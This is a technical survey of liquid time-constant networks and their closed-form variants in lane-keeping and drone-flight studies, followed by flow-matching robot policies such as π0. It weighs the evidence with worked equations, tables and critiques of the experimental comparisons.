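A unit in a CT-RNN always decays at the same rate. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, write its equation as

dx/dt = −x/τ + f

where f is the output of a small network that receives the inputs and the activations of the units. Without f, the activation x loses 63% of its value in one time constant τ. The LTC multiplies f by the distance between x and a trained level A:

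dx/dt = −x/τ + f (A − x) = −(1/τ + f) x + f A

Now f also affects the rate of decay, and the effective time constant is τ/(1 + τf). A strong input makes the unit faster.

Take one unit with τ = 1 second, A = 1 and f = 4σ(I), where I is the input and σ is the sigmoid. If the input stays constant, the two kinds of unit settle as follows:

| Input I | f | LTC time constant | LTC final level | CT-RNN time constant | CT-RNN final level |
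|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.07 | 0.93 s | 0.07 | 1 s | 0.07 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.33 s | 0.67 | 1 s | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 0.20 s | 0.80 | 1 s | 3.93 |

When the input jumps from −4 to 4, the LTC unit covers most of the distance to its new level in 0.2 seconds, but its activation takes almost a second to fade when the input drops back. The two speeds differ even though the unit has only one τ. A CT-RNN unit takes equally long in both directions.

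Hasani and colleagues prove that the effective time constant stays within a fixed range, here 0.2 to 1 second, and that the activation stays between 0 and A if A is positive. They call this stability because the activations remain bounded however large the input becomes. A CT-RNN with the same bounded f also has bounded activations, with a limit of 4 in the example. The result covers only the hidden state and does not guarantee that the car stays on the road.

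The factor A − x comes from biology. At a chemical synapse, a signal from one nerve cell pulls the voltage of the next towards a particular level, and the pull weakens as the voltage approaches that level. An electrical synapse passes current directly. Testing whether the chemical form improves control requires changing the synapse while keeping the wiring fixed. Researchers have set up this comparison for lane keeping in a photorealistic simulator, with both sparse and fully connected networks. The road test below changed the synapse and the wiring together.

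LTC equations are often stiff, so Hasani and colleagues designed a solver for them. Its step of length h is

x_new = (x + h f A) / (1 + h (1/τ + f))

Suppose the unit in the example starts at 0 and receives an input of 4. With a step length of h = 0.5, Euler's method gives 1.96 and then −0.91, and the swings keep growing. The exact values are 0.73 and 0.79. The special solver gives 0.57 and then 0.73, so it lags behind the exact solution but does not overshoot. Training backpropagates through the special solver's steps, so the finished controller depends on that solver and its step length, as in the earlier examples.

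### Worm-inspired wiring and the closed form

A neural circuit policy (NCP) arranges LTC units in four sparsely connected layers, modeled on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Sensory neurons receive image features, interneurons combine them, command neurons have most of the feedback connections, and motor neurons produce the commands. In one drone controller with 18 interneurons, 12 command neurons and 4 motor neurons, each of the 128 image features connects to 6 interneurons. That makes 768 connections, a third of the 2,304 in a fully connected layer. The command neurons have four recurrent connections among them, and each motor neuron has six incoming connections. A random seed determines which neurons connect, so only the general layout comes from the worm.

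An LTC still needs several solver steps for every image. The closed-form continuous-time network (CfC) replaces them with a formula based on an approximate solution of the LTC equation:

x(t) = σ(−f t) g + (1 − σ(−f t)) h

Here t is the time since the last input, and f, g and h are three networks that share their first layers. The formula blends two candidate values, g and h, and when f is positive, the blend moves towards h as time passes. With f = 2, g = 0 and h = 1, the activation is 0.50 at t = 0, 0.66 after a third of a second and 0.88 after one second. *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks* (Quach, Chahine and colleagues, 2024) reports that avoiding a solver makes the calculation between 10 and 100,000 times faster.

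The CfC is better described as a recurrent network that takes the elapsed time as an extra input, because it is no longer strictly a differential equation. When no time has passed, a trajectory of a differential equation is still at its starting value, whereas this formula gives the average of g and h, whatever the previous activation was. This matters for interpreting the flight tests, because the most successful liquid networks in them were CfCs.

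### Lane keeping on the road

In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues trained an NCP to keep a car in its lane. A convolutional network, a standard image-processing network, reduced each camera image to 32 features, and 19 control neurons with 253 synapses computed the steering command from them. The researchers compared this controller with a convolutional network without memory, a CT-RNN and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used discrete-time recurrent network whose gates control what it stores. All four drove with clean images and with added noise of variance 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

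The LSTM was the most accurate on recorded drives, but it failed to drive properly under disturbances. The NCP was more robust, and Lechner and colleagues also claim that its few neurons make it easier to interpret. The LSTM's result is useful even apart from liquid networks because it shows that a low error on recordings does not guarantee good driving.

Steering errors can accumulate in a road test, called a closed-loop test, because each command affects the next camera image. Suppose a controller leaves the car pointing half a degree away from the lane's direction. At 10 metres per second, the car drifts sideways by about 9 centimetres each second and is almost a metre off after ten seconds. By then the camera images look different from any in the training data, and the next command may be worse. In a test on recorded drives, called an open-loop test, the error doesn't accumulate because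 the human driver has already corrected the car's position before the next image.

The road test gives weaker evidence about which architecture is best. Lechner and colleagues chose the training settings by trying them on the recorded data, without an exhaustive search, and stopped training early to prevent overfitting. The LSTM had ranked too high on the recorded data, so that data was also an unreliable guide to the LSTM's best settings, and a differently trained LSTM might have driven better. The NCP also differed from the CT-RNN in sparsity as well as in its synapses. Yuan (2020) reports that the NCP's control network was 241 times sparser than the CT-RNN's and 970 times sparser than the LSTM's.

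The figure of 19 neurons also leaves out most of the controller. Towards AI reports that the whole system has 75,000 parameters. If each synapse has four parameters, the 253 synapses account for about 1,000 of them. Nearly all the others must then be in the convolutional network, which determines what information reaches the 19 neurons. The complete system was still small for its time. According to Yuan, it was one sixty-third the size of the convolutional network it was compared with. But someone who understood all 19 neurons would also have to work out what the 32 features represent.

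### Flying a drone to a chair

Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, tested a larger change of surroundings. They trained six controllers on images and commands from a human pilot's flights of a quadrotor towards five targets in a wood. They also added artificial approaches to the training set, each made by cropping a still image more and more tightly around the target. In the main test, the drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair. It had to come within 2 metres and keep the chair in the centre of the image for 10 seconds. A flight failed if the chair left the field of view for good or the drone took more than 30 seconds to reach it.

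The test sites were the original spot in the wood, another spot nearby, a lawn on the MIT campus and a brick patio with several other chairs, some of them red. Each controller made 40 flights at each site:

| Controller | How it handles time | Original wood | Nearby wood | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | Formula with elapsed time | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| NCP | LTC differential equation | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
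| LSTM | Discrete steps | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | Recurrent network with a neural ODE | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | Gated recurrent network with a neural ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| TCN | Convolution over past images | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The CfC's lead over the LSTM on the patio is too large to be explained by chance variation between flights alone. The CfC succeeded 27 times and the LSTM 11 times, a difference of 40 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 20 to 60). The NCP's lead over the LSTM there is less certain, at 25 points (interval 4 to 46). On the lawn, the NCP had two fewer successes than the LSTM.

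The controllers also flew from greater distances in the wood, with ten flights each. From 20 metres, twice the training distance, the CfC reached the chair nine times, the NCP five times, the ODE-RNN once and the others never. From 30 metres, the CfC succeeded twice and the NCP once. These samples are small, and the published table contains at least one mistake. It gives the TCN a success rate of 5% at 10 metres, which is impossible in ten flights.

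The networks ranked less consistently when Chahine and colleagues turned the chair or covered part of it. When they turned it by 90 degrees, the CfC's success rate fell by about 10% and the LSTM's by half. When they covered half of it with a black curtain, the NCP and the ODE-RNN kept their earlier success rates, while the CfC's fell by about 30% and the LSTM's by about 60%. The ODE-RNN's rate could not have fallen far, since it had reached the uncovered chair in only 17.5% of its flights on the lawn.

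In a longer test, the drone had to visit three chairs among decoys. The CfC completed 70% of its runs (14 of 20) and the LSTM 30%. A separate hand-written routine detected when the drone was close to a chair, flew it upwards until the chair was out of view and then returned control to the network. The networks therefore did not plan the routes, and the test measures repeated approaches to a target more than navigation. In another test, the drone followed a chair that the researchers carried between checkpoints on the lawn. The CfC reached 8.8 checkpoints on average and the LSTM 5.8, excluding flights in which the drone never started following the chair.

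### Is the robustness exclusive to liquid networks?

Chahine and colleagues conclude that only liquid networks, in both their differential-equation and closed-form versions, reach this level of robustness. Kao (2022), a co-author, makes the same claim in his MIT thesis *Robust Flight Navigation with Liquid Neural Networks*, but the thesis presents the same study, so it is not independent support.

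The flights do not support such a broad claim. Three of the four rivals had trouble even at the original spot, where the TCN succeeded in 7.5% of flights, the GRU-ODE in 50% and the ODE-RNN in 62.5%. If a controller has not learned the task there, testing it elsewhere shows little about how well its architecture adapts. The LSTM was the only strong competitor, and it matched the NCP on the lawn. The comparison also did not include transformers or larger image networks. Chahine and colleagues acknowledge that very large models can generalise well, but consider them too slow for a drone's onboard computer.

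The results also do not show an advantage for continuous time itself. The two controllers that combined a conventional recurrent network with a neural ODE did worse than the discrete-time LSTM at almost every site, and the CfC, which solves no differential equation, did best on the lawn and the patio. The gating, the sparse wiring or some other feature of liquid networks may help, but these experiments did not vary such features one at a time.

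Chahine and colleagues argue that the causal form of an LTC directs training towards the target and away from the background. Earlier work had proved that an LTC has the form of a dynamic causal model, a type of equation with separate terms for outside interventions and for the system's internal couplings, if f is bounded, increasing and sufficiently smooth. But the proof applies to every LTC with such an f, even an untrained one, so it cannot show that a trained network has learned to respond to the chair rather than, say, the patch of shade around it. The flights on the patio are better evidence for that, because the background had changed and there were other chairs nearby.

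They also report flights in which the LSTM's drone flew away even though its convolutional network still responded to the chair, according to a map of the influential image regions. This suggests that the recurrent part can fail even when the image processing works. The controllers' convolutional networks had the same layout, but each was trained together with its own recurrent part, so the learned image features could differ too. Swapping the trained convolutional networks between controllers, with some retraining of the recurrent parts, would help separate the effect of the image features from that of the recurrent part.

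### From a simulated room to real flight

Quach and colleagues trained drone controllers entirely in simulation. They reconstructed an indoor flight room from 430 phone photographs using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as millions of small, blurred blobs of colour and can render it from any position. A physics engine simulated the drone's motion. The drone had to approach a coloured sphere, stop, and turn left if it was red or right if it was blue. An automatic controller that was given the sphere's position provided the demonstrations. Many of them began with the sphere at the edge of the image so that the networks would learn to recover from poor positions.

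All the liquid networks in this study were CfCs. One trained on images at irregular intervals, corresponding to rates between 1 and 10 per second, and two others trained at fixed rates of 3 and 9 per second. The LSTM trained at 3 per second. The real drone was a different and much larger model than the simulated one, and it processed about 2.6 images per second. In the real room, cardboard discs served as targets. The team then flew the best liquid network and the LSTM outdoors on a campus lawn:

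| Controller | Simulated room (100 runs) | Real room (40 flights) | Lawn (40 flights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CfC, irregular intervals | 96% | 75% | 50% |
| CfC, 3 images per second | 79% | 55% | – |
| CfC, 9 images per second | 64% | 55% | – |
| LSTM, 3 images per second | 72% | 12.5% | 0% |

The fairest comparison is between the CfC and the LSTM trained on the same data at 3 images per second. They performed similarly in simulation, but in the real room the CfC succeeded 22 times and the LSTM 5 times. This is strong evidence that these two trained networks differed in how well they worked under real conditions. The CfC still did much worse on red targets, with a success rate of 25%, compared with 85% on blue ones. In a separate outdoor demonstration, the CfC trained on irregular intervals passed five targets in a row.

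The networks also differ in size. The recurrent part has 12,300 parameters in the CfC and 308,000 in the LSTM, 25 times as many. Both controllers also use a convolutional network with 103,700 parameters, so the totals are 116,000 and 411,700, a ratio of about 3.5. An LSTM with a recurrent part as small as the CfC's might have overfitted less to the simulated room. Quach and colleagues chose the LSTM's size by its error on recorded data, so the flights do not show how a smaller one would have performed.

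Liquid networks did not work well under every change of appearance. When the team trained the controllers on plain, unrealistic graphics and tested them in the photorealistic room, none reached the first target in more than 23 of 100 runs, and the CfC trained on irregular intervals failed to start its turns. The transfer therefore depended on realistic training images. Quach and colleagues advise randomising the simulated scenes when the real environment differs greatly from the training one.

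The experiments also test the claim that continuous-time networks can handle any sampling rate. In the plain simulator, the controllers had to pass up to 100 targets in a row while processing 3 images per second. Over ten starting positions, the CfC trained at that rate passed an average of 83.4 targets, and the one trained on irregular intervals passed 56.1. The CfC trained at 9 images per second averaged only 2.3. Its formula included the elapsed time, but that time was always a ninth of a second during training, so the network had not learned how to respond to a third of a second. The continuous form lets a designer train on varied intervals, and most of the benefit comes from that training. *LNN-Fly* (2026) also studies timing mismatch, in continuous-time networks for drones that avoid obstacles.

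### Repeating the training

An LSTM can also receive the elapsed time as an ordinary input. Quach and colleagues tried this in the plain simulator, where they trained five copies of the modified LSTM and five of the CfC with irregular intervals. The table ranks the five copies of each network by the average number of targets they passed, out of a possible 100:

| Controller | Best copy | Second | Third (median) | Fourth | Worst copy | Mean |
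|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 94.4 | 94.2 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 41.1 |
| LSTM with elapsed time | 9.9 | 9.8 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 6.0 |

Quach and colleagues attribute the difference in the means to the architecture, but the medians are almost equal. Two of the five CfCs were excellent, and three were about as poor as the LSTMs. CfCs can evidently learn a policy that none of these LSTMs learned, which is an advantage for a team that can train several copies and test them all. But a single training run would more likely than not have produced a CfC that passed fewer than ten targets.

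Another test placed a single target in a corner of the image, a situation the training data covered well. Each network had five copies, and each copy ran 100 trials. The ordinary LSTM did best, with an average success rate of 95%, followed by the CfC with irregular intervals at 89%, the CfC trained at 3 images per second at 74%, and the CfC trained at 9 images per second at 49%. Two copies of the last network never succeeded, and another always did.

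These results weaken the evidence from real flights in both drone studies. Quach and colleagues trained each architecture five times and flew the network with the lowest error on held-out recordings. Chahine and colleagues also chose one tuned model per architecture by its error on recorded data. Forty flights with one network measure how reliably that network flies, but not how often training would produce an equally good one. If results in the wood varied as much between training runs as they did in the plain simulator, retraining could have changed the ranking. Flying five separately trained CfCs and five separately trained LSTMs eight times each would have compared the architectures better with the same number of flights.

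### Driving tests of larger image networks

Some of the inventors of liquid networks have since published results that suggest other explanations for robust driving. In *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2022) trained 21 image networks on about five hours of driving from a full-size car and tested them in closed loop in a simulator that generates new camera views from the recordings. Each network steered 200 runs at constant speed in each of five conditions: summer and winter, which were in the training data, and autumn, spring and night, which were not. A run ended when the car left the road or completed a set distance.

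In summer and winter, none of the 21 networks crashed, even though the simulated drives did not overlap with the training drives. Lechner and colleagues credit careful training. They tuned each network separately, trained it for a long time without stopping early, varied the image colours and added examples of recovering from a bad position. The controllers in the 2020 road test were trained with early stopping and a less thorough search for good settings, so training rather than architecture may explain some of the comparison controllers' failures.

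No network was free of crashes in the new conditions. At night, crash rates ranged from 16% to 67%. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the change of conditions harms performance almost regardless of the architecture, and they recommend more varied data. Their numbers allow a second reading, because the best network crashed in 88 of its 1,000 runs and the worst in 239. Size seems to explain part of this difference. The study included a tiny and a small version of six network families, and in five of them the larger version crashed less often:

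| Network family | Crashes in 1,000 runs, tiny version | Crashes in 1,000 runs, small version |
|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer | 198 | 199 |
| Vision Transformer | 207 | 131 |
| Swin Transformer | 187 | 133 |
| MLP-Mixer | 174 | 130 |
| gMLP | 180 | 88 |
| FNet | 225 | 173 |

A simple network with seven convolutional layers crashed 145 times, fewer than most of the newer designs, so larger or newer models do not always perform better. In a later version of the work, *Overparametrization helps offline-to-online generalization of closed-loop control from pixels*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2024) name scale as the strongest factor in generalising to new conditions, whatever the architecture. They predict that robots trained by imitation will use ever larger models.

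The 21 networks in the 2022 study were neither continuous in time nor recurrent. Lechner and colleagues mention such mechanisms only as a direction for future work. Their results therefore do not refute the drone studies, which compared different recurrent parts behind the same small type of image network, but they do limit what can be concluded from the drone and road results. Since 21 ordinary networks can keep to a lane in familiar conditions without a crash, an NCP's success at the same task is not evidence of a special ability. In unfamiliar conditions, a larger image network might improve performance as much as a liquid recurrent part does, and it might make the choice of recurrent part less important. Testing an NCP, a CfC and an LSTM behind both a small and a large image network, on the same autumn, spring and night drives, would test both possibilities.

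Although the two lines of work share some authors, the drone studies recommend a compact recurrent network with a suitable structure, while the driving studies recommend a larger one. Both can be right if the best size depends on the available computer. The drone's onboard computer had to process the images and run the network, and it managed fewer than three images per second. A much larger network would have slowed it further, but a car can carry a more powerful computer.

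### Tests by other groups

Hasani, Lechner, Amini, Rus and Grosu introduced the LTC. At least three of them co-wrote each of the road and flight studies above, and four co-wrote the 2022 simulator study, which has six authors. The tests therefore share training methods, software and habits of choosing baselines, and both drone studies used the same model of quadrotor. This overlap does not make the results wrong, and the same researchers published the unfavourable retraining results and the evidence for larger networks. A team with its own drone, training code and preferred LSTM settings could test whether the advantage depends on any of these.

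The 2021 paper *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* joins two NCPs to imitate the brain's left and right hemispheres. The work started with a driving simulator and then used comma.ai's recordings of real drives. The view in a recording does not change in response to the network's steering, so a test on such data cannot reproduce the closed-loop comparison in which the NCP overtook the LSTM.

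## Robot policies that generate each action by solving a differential equation

The liquid networks in the road and flight tests compute one command for each camera image. Many recent robot policies, including some that fold laundry, instead integrate a neural ODE that turns random numbers into a short sequence of movements. These policies also learn by imitation. Researchers disagree about why they work so well, and in controlled comparisons on common benchmarks, the differential equation often makes little difference.

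### From noise to a block of actions

Flow matching, the usual training method, needs recordings of a person operating the robot. Each training example pairs an observation o (camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint angles) with the block A of actions that followed it. Training draws a block of random noise ε of the same size and a number τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two blocks:

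A^τ = (1 − τ) ε + τ A

As τ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the noise to the recorded actions, with the constant velocity A − ε. A network v learns to predict this velocity from the mixture, τ and the observation by minimising

L(θ) = E ‖v(A^τ, τ, o; θ) − (A − ε)‖²

where E is the average over recordings, noise and values of τ. Lines that lead to different recorded actions can pass through the same mixture. The loss is then smallest if v is the average of their velocities.

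The robot's computer generates a block of actions by drawing fresh noise and integrating dA/dτ = v(A, τ, o; θ) from τ = 0 to τ = 1, usually in a few Euler steps. The robot then executes the block. Training needs no solver because each example supplies the target velocity. Solver errors therefore do not affect what the field learns, as they do for a learned plant model, but the generated actions still depend on the number of steps.

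Since the integration variable τ is not the robot's time, the vector field describes how the policy generates an action, and a fixed point in it does not mean that the arm comes to rest. The streaming flow policy, a 2025 design that *Conditional Optimal Transport and Triangular Maps for Imitation Learning* (2026) cites, is one exception because it treats the sequence of actions itself as the trajectory of the flow.

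### An expert who steers both ways

Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead and the expert steers −1 or +1 equally often. A policy trained by plain regression with a squared-error loss outputs the average, 0, and hits the obstacle.

The ideal flow has an exact formula. If the mixture has the value a, the expected recorded action is tanh(τa/(1−τ)²), because a positive mixture is more likely to have come from +1 than from −1. The velocity A − ε equals (A − a)/(1 − τ), so its average is

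v(a, τ) = (tanh(τa/(1−τ)²) − a)/(1−τ)

At τ = 0.5 and a = 0.2, the velocity is (0.38 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.36, towards +1. At τ = 0 it is −a, towards 0, because pure noise carries no information about the expert's choice. Near a = 0, the velocity points towards 0 until τ reaches about 0.38 and away from 0 after that. With an accurate solver, every positive starting value ends at +1 and every negative one at −1, so the policy steers each way half the time.

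With few steps, Euler's method can miss both actions:

| Euler steps | Result from noise 0.1 | Result from noise 0.5 | Share of noise draws that end between −0.9 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 11% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | under 0.1% |

A single Euler step always gives the regression answer. If the expert had only one action for each observation, that answer would be correct and further steps would add nothing. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) studies single-step Euler integration in flow-matching policies. *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) saves steps with MeanFlow instead, in which the network learns the average velocity over an interval. From noise 0.5, the average velocity over the whole interval is +0.5, so one MeanFlow step reaches +1, whereas one Euler step uses the starting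 velocity of −0.5 and ends at 0, the regression answer.

### π0 and related models

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known policy of this kind, developed at the company Physical Intelligence. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns images and a written instruction into robot commands. Its larger part is a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, pre-trained on images and text from the internet. The smaller part, called the action expert (300 million parameters), receives the joint angles and the unfinished block of actions and outputs the velocity.

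A block contains 50 actions of 18 numbers each, so the solver's state has 900 numbers. The solver takes ten Euler steps. The observation doesn't change during these steps, so the large network runs once per block and only the action expert runs ten times. On a consumer graphics card the whole calculation takes 73 milliseconds, including 27 milliseconds for the ten steps. A robot that acts 50 times per second executes 25 actions before the next calculation, so it follows a fixed schedule for half a second, like the open-loop controller of the sliding block.

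Black and colleagues print the training target as ε − A, but their solver moves from noise to action, which requires A − ε. They train more often at low values of τ because they think the hard part of the problem is predicting the average action from an observation, which the network must do at τ = 0.

The pre-training data included more than 10,000 hours of recordings from seven robot configurations and 68 tasks. Black and colleagues first tested π0 on five tasks without further training. They ran ten episodes per task and gave partial credit for partial success. π0 had the best score on all five tasks and was nearly perfect at folding shirts and at the easier of two table-clearing tasks. The baselines were OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that outputs single actions, and Octo, a 93-million-parameter model that generates blocks of actions by diffusion. A version of π0 trained for no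 more steps than the baselines also beat both.

After fine-tuning on individual tasks, π0 performed tasks that take 5 to 20 minutes, such as folding laundry from a bin, assembling a cardboard box and packing eggs. It averaged more than half of the maximum score on each task over ten trials. Black and colleagues could not solve these tasks with other methods, so they compared π0 only with versions of itself. Pre-training helped most on the hardest tasks.

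These results show that a flow-matching policy can carry out long, delicate tasks on real robots, but not how much the flow contributes, because π0 also differs from its rivals in size, training data and the use of blocks. Octo also turns noise into actions step by step. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, explains that diffusion and flow matching overlap and differ mainly in the path from noise to data, the weighting of the loss and the sampling rules. Ten trials per task are also too few to measure success rates precisely, since even a policy that folded ten shirts out of ten might have a true success rate of only 70%.

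Other groups have adopted the same arrangement. *GR00T N1* (2025) presents NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, in which a separate transformer generates actions by flow matching, using image and text features from a vision-language model. *ScaleVLA* (2026) scales the approach to 552 billion parameters. It trains only the part that produces the velocity, on features precomputed by the large network, and takes four Euler steps per block.

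### Regression with the same network

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) trained flow policies and regression policies with identical networks to isolate the effect of the flow. The regression policies received zeros in place of the noise and τ, and predicted the action directly. Across 28 benchmarks, the flow policies led by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, most of which required high precision, such as Tool-Hang, a simulated insertion task. The choice of network and the length of the action block mattered more than whether the policy used a flow.

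Pan and colleagues tested the usual explanation for the success of generative policies, which is that they can choose between several valid actions instead of averaging them, as in the steering example. They averaged the flow's output over 64 noise draws before executing it. In the steering example, the average would be close to 0 and the policy would usually fail. On the benchmarks, success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% on Kitchen and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang. They also generated many actions for situations that looked ambiguous, such as a T-shaped block that the robot could push from either side, and found that the actions formed a single cluster.

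A third test used new demonstrations generated by a trained flow policy with its noise fixed at zero, so each observation had only one action. The flow's lead over regression shrank from 20 percentage points (78% against 58%) to 8 (72% against 64%). Pan and colleagues emphasize the remaining gap, but the lead fell by more than half, so variation in the human demonstrations probably explains much of the flow's advantage. This variation need not come from distinct strategies, since human recordings also contain hesitation and mistakes.

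Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage to combining noise during training with repeated computation that has a training target at each step. Their minimal iterative policy (MIP) has only these two features and runs the network twice. The first pass predicts the action from the observation, and the second receives 0.9 times this prediction and refines it. In training, the second pass receives 0.9 times the recorded action plus 0.1 times random noise. MIP uses no noise when it acts, and in the steering example its ideal answer is 0, as it is for regression. It still performed about as well as the flow on the benchmarks. A version with training noise but only one pass did no better than regression, and a version with two passes but no noise did worse.

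They also fine-tuned π0 with each objective on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 130 tasks, and measured success on four groups of tasks:

| Task group | Regression, squared error | Regression, absolute error | Flow matching | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 92.6% | 95.2% | 97.4% | 95.8% |
| Goal | 94.6% | 88.0% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| Spatial | 97.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 97.6% |
| LIBERO-10 | 78.0% | 62.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |

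Flow matching and MIP are practically equal, and regression with squared error is close behind. Each column comes from one training checkpoint, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. All four versions started from a network pre-trained with flow matching, so the table compares objectives for fine-tuning, not for pre-training. The result for absolute error also depends on the implementation. *Physical AI* cites OpenVLA-OFT, another fine-tuned model, whose regression on absolute error matched a diffusion version on LIBERO.

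Pan and colleagues suggest that repeated refinement keeps actions close to those that experts take in similar states, even when the robot has drifted from the recorded situations. In their measurements, flow and MIP did this better than regression, although all three predicted held-out recordings about equally well. They acknowledge knowing of no mechanism for this effect. *OGPO* (2026) repeats their account when describing MIP, but this is not a further test of it.

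### The effect of unusual demonstrations

Zhou, You and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning*. They found that the prediction errors of trained policies include many more extreme values than a normal distribution would. Because the gradient of the squared error is proportional to the error, a few badly predicted examples dominate regression training, and the network may fit the ordinary ones poorly.

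Flow matching reduces this problem because the network receives a noisy copy of the recorded action as an input. When τ is near 1, the copy is close to the action, even if the action is unusual. Even using A^τ/τ as a crude estimate of the action gives a velocity error of just ε/τ, which depends only on the noise and τ. Zhou and colleagues measured the gradients during training and found that they were spread more evenly across examples at low noise, but that poorly predicted examples still dominated at high noise.

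If this explanation is right, a better loss should help regression without any flow. Zhou and colleagues let the network predict a typical error size for each observation along with the action, and they replaced the normal distribution with Student's t, which allows for extreme values. Each example's gradient is then proportional to its error times a weight

w = (c + 1)/(c + s)

where s is the mean squared error relative to the predicted size and c is a constant. With c = 1, an example with an error of the predicted size has a weight of 1. If the error is ten times as large, s is 100 and the weight is 0.02, so the example pulls on the prediction only a fifth as strongly as the ordinary one. Under the squared error it would pull ten times as strongly.

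They trained policies from scratch with each loss. The generative baseline was diffusion on RoboMimic and flow matching on RoboCasa-GR1:

| Benchmark and network | Generative policy | Regression, squared error | Regression, Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMimic, U-Net | 84.7% | 72.3% | 85.6% |
| RoboMimic, transformer | 84.1% | 74.6% | 82.9% |
| RoboCasa-GR1, GR00T N1.7 action head | 14.0% | 5.8% | 33.5% |

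The RoboMimic figures are averages over nine tasks, three training runs per task and the last ten checkpoints of each run, so they are fairly reliable. The new loss closed a gap of about ten points with a single pass through the network. Good performance on these tasks therefore doesn't require repeated computation, although that may be one way to achieve it. Zhou and colleagues also report competitive results on real robots and with fine-tuned pre-trained models. They criticize Pan and colleagues' measurements for not distinguishing between staying close to expert actions and simply generalizing better to new states.

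The two groups agree that the flow's advantage on these benchmarks doesn't come mainly from choosing between several actions. A designer who wants fast responses can therefore try regression with a suitable loss first, and use a flow if the demonstrations contain real alternatives.

### Tasks with real alternatives

In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) measured how often such alternatives occur by clustering the action blocks that followed similar observations and counting the clusters. For blocks of 30 actions, the average was 1.01 clusters on Push-T, 1.03 on LIBERO and 1.23 on Kitchen, the highest of the five simulated benchmarks. The data in Pan and colleagues' tests therefore rarely contained alternative actions.

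Datres and colleagues recorded a task on a real surgical robot, which could grasp tissue in two ways. The estimate for this task was 2.27 for blocks of 30 actions. The regression policy averaged the two grasps and never succeeded, as expected from the steering example. Another policy learned only one of the grasps and still succeeded in 85% of trials. The robot therefore needs to choose one valid action, but it does not need to reproduce all of them.

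A flow can reproduce several alternatives. In a two-dimensional navigation task with four openings in *MARS Policy* (2026), a flow-matching policy went through them 20, 24, 29 and 24 times in 100 runs. But a flow's reliability can fall as the number of alternatives grows. On four synthetic tasks, Datres and colleagues measured success rates of 100% with two routes, 99% with four, and 47% and 41% on the two tasks with sixteen. Regression failed on all four tasks.

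An ODE maps nearby noise values to nearby actions unless its field very strongly stretches the space between them. Datres and colleagues prove that, up to constants, L/Δ limits the number of separate actions a policy can produce with appreciable probability, where L is the largest factor by which the map from noise to action stretches distances and Δ is the distance between the actions. If L is too small, some noise values must lead to actions between the valid ones. On the two tasks with sixteen routes, about half of the intermediate noise values they sampled did so. Techniques that make a network smoother for stability can therefore make this problem worse.

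### Looking inside these policies

Researchers inspecting a flow-matching policy can examine the large network that interprets the images and the instruction, or the velocity field that turns noise into actions. Most of the tools come from research on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that expresses the policy's activations as a combination of a few features, which may each have a recognisable meaning. Steering shifts the activations in a chosen direction while the policy runs, to test whether its behaviour changes. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) and *DiMaS* (2026) all apply such tools to robot policies. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that earlier robot-learning papers showed attention maps or distributions of actions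 but did not analyse internal representations.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes a finding from a study by Grant and colleagues of five vision-language-action models, which process images, words and joint angles as a sequence of positions, each with its own activations. Averaging the activations over all positions destroyed information that the policy needed for its actions, even though the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations accurately. For example, activations of +1 and −1 at two positions have the same average as 0 and 0, so the average cannot distinguish the two cases. Low reconstruction error therefore does not by itself show that an autoencoder's features include what controls the robot.

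The same paper points out that no earlier study had systematically examined how these models respond internally to changes in the instruction, or where in their action-decoding parts this happens. In π0 that part is the action expert, which computes the velocity field. Steering the large network changes the information the action expert receives, and so changes the whole field. Steering can show that a feature influences the action, but not how the field turns the feature into a movement. The large network and the action expert are also hard to separate in π0, because they exchange information in every attention layer. The separation is clearer in *ScaleVLA*, because robot training changes only the part that produces the velocity.

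Researchers have studied the learned vector field mainly through the actions it produces. The clusters that Pan and colleagues plotted are the endpoints of many trajectories for one observation. They also measured how strongly the action changes when the observation changes slightly. The average sensitivity on Push-T was 0.45 for the flow and 0.90 for regression, and on Tool-Hang it was 1.41 for the flow and 1.71 for regression. Solving an ODE therefore did not make these policies more sensitive to the observation. Such tests show what the flow does in the sampled situations but not which units produce that behavior. Researchers cannot draw the whole field for π0, because it has 900 dimensions and changes with every camera image. But they could hold the image and the noise fixed, alter one unit of the action expert, and compare the trajectories step by step to find at which τ the unit affects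 the action.

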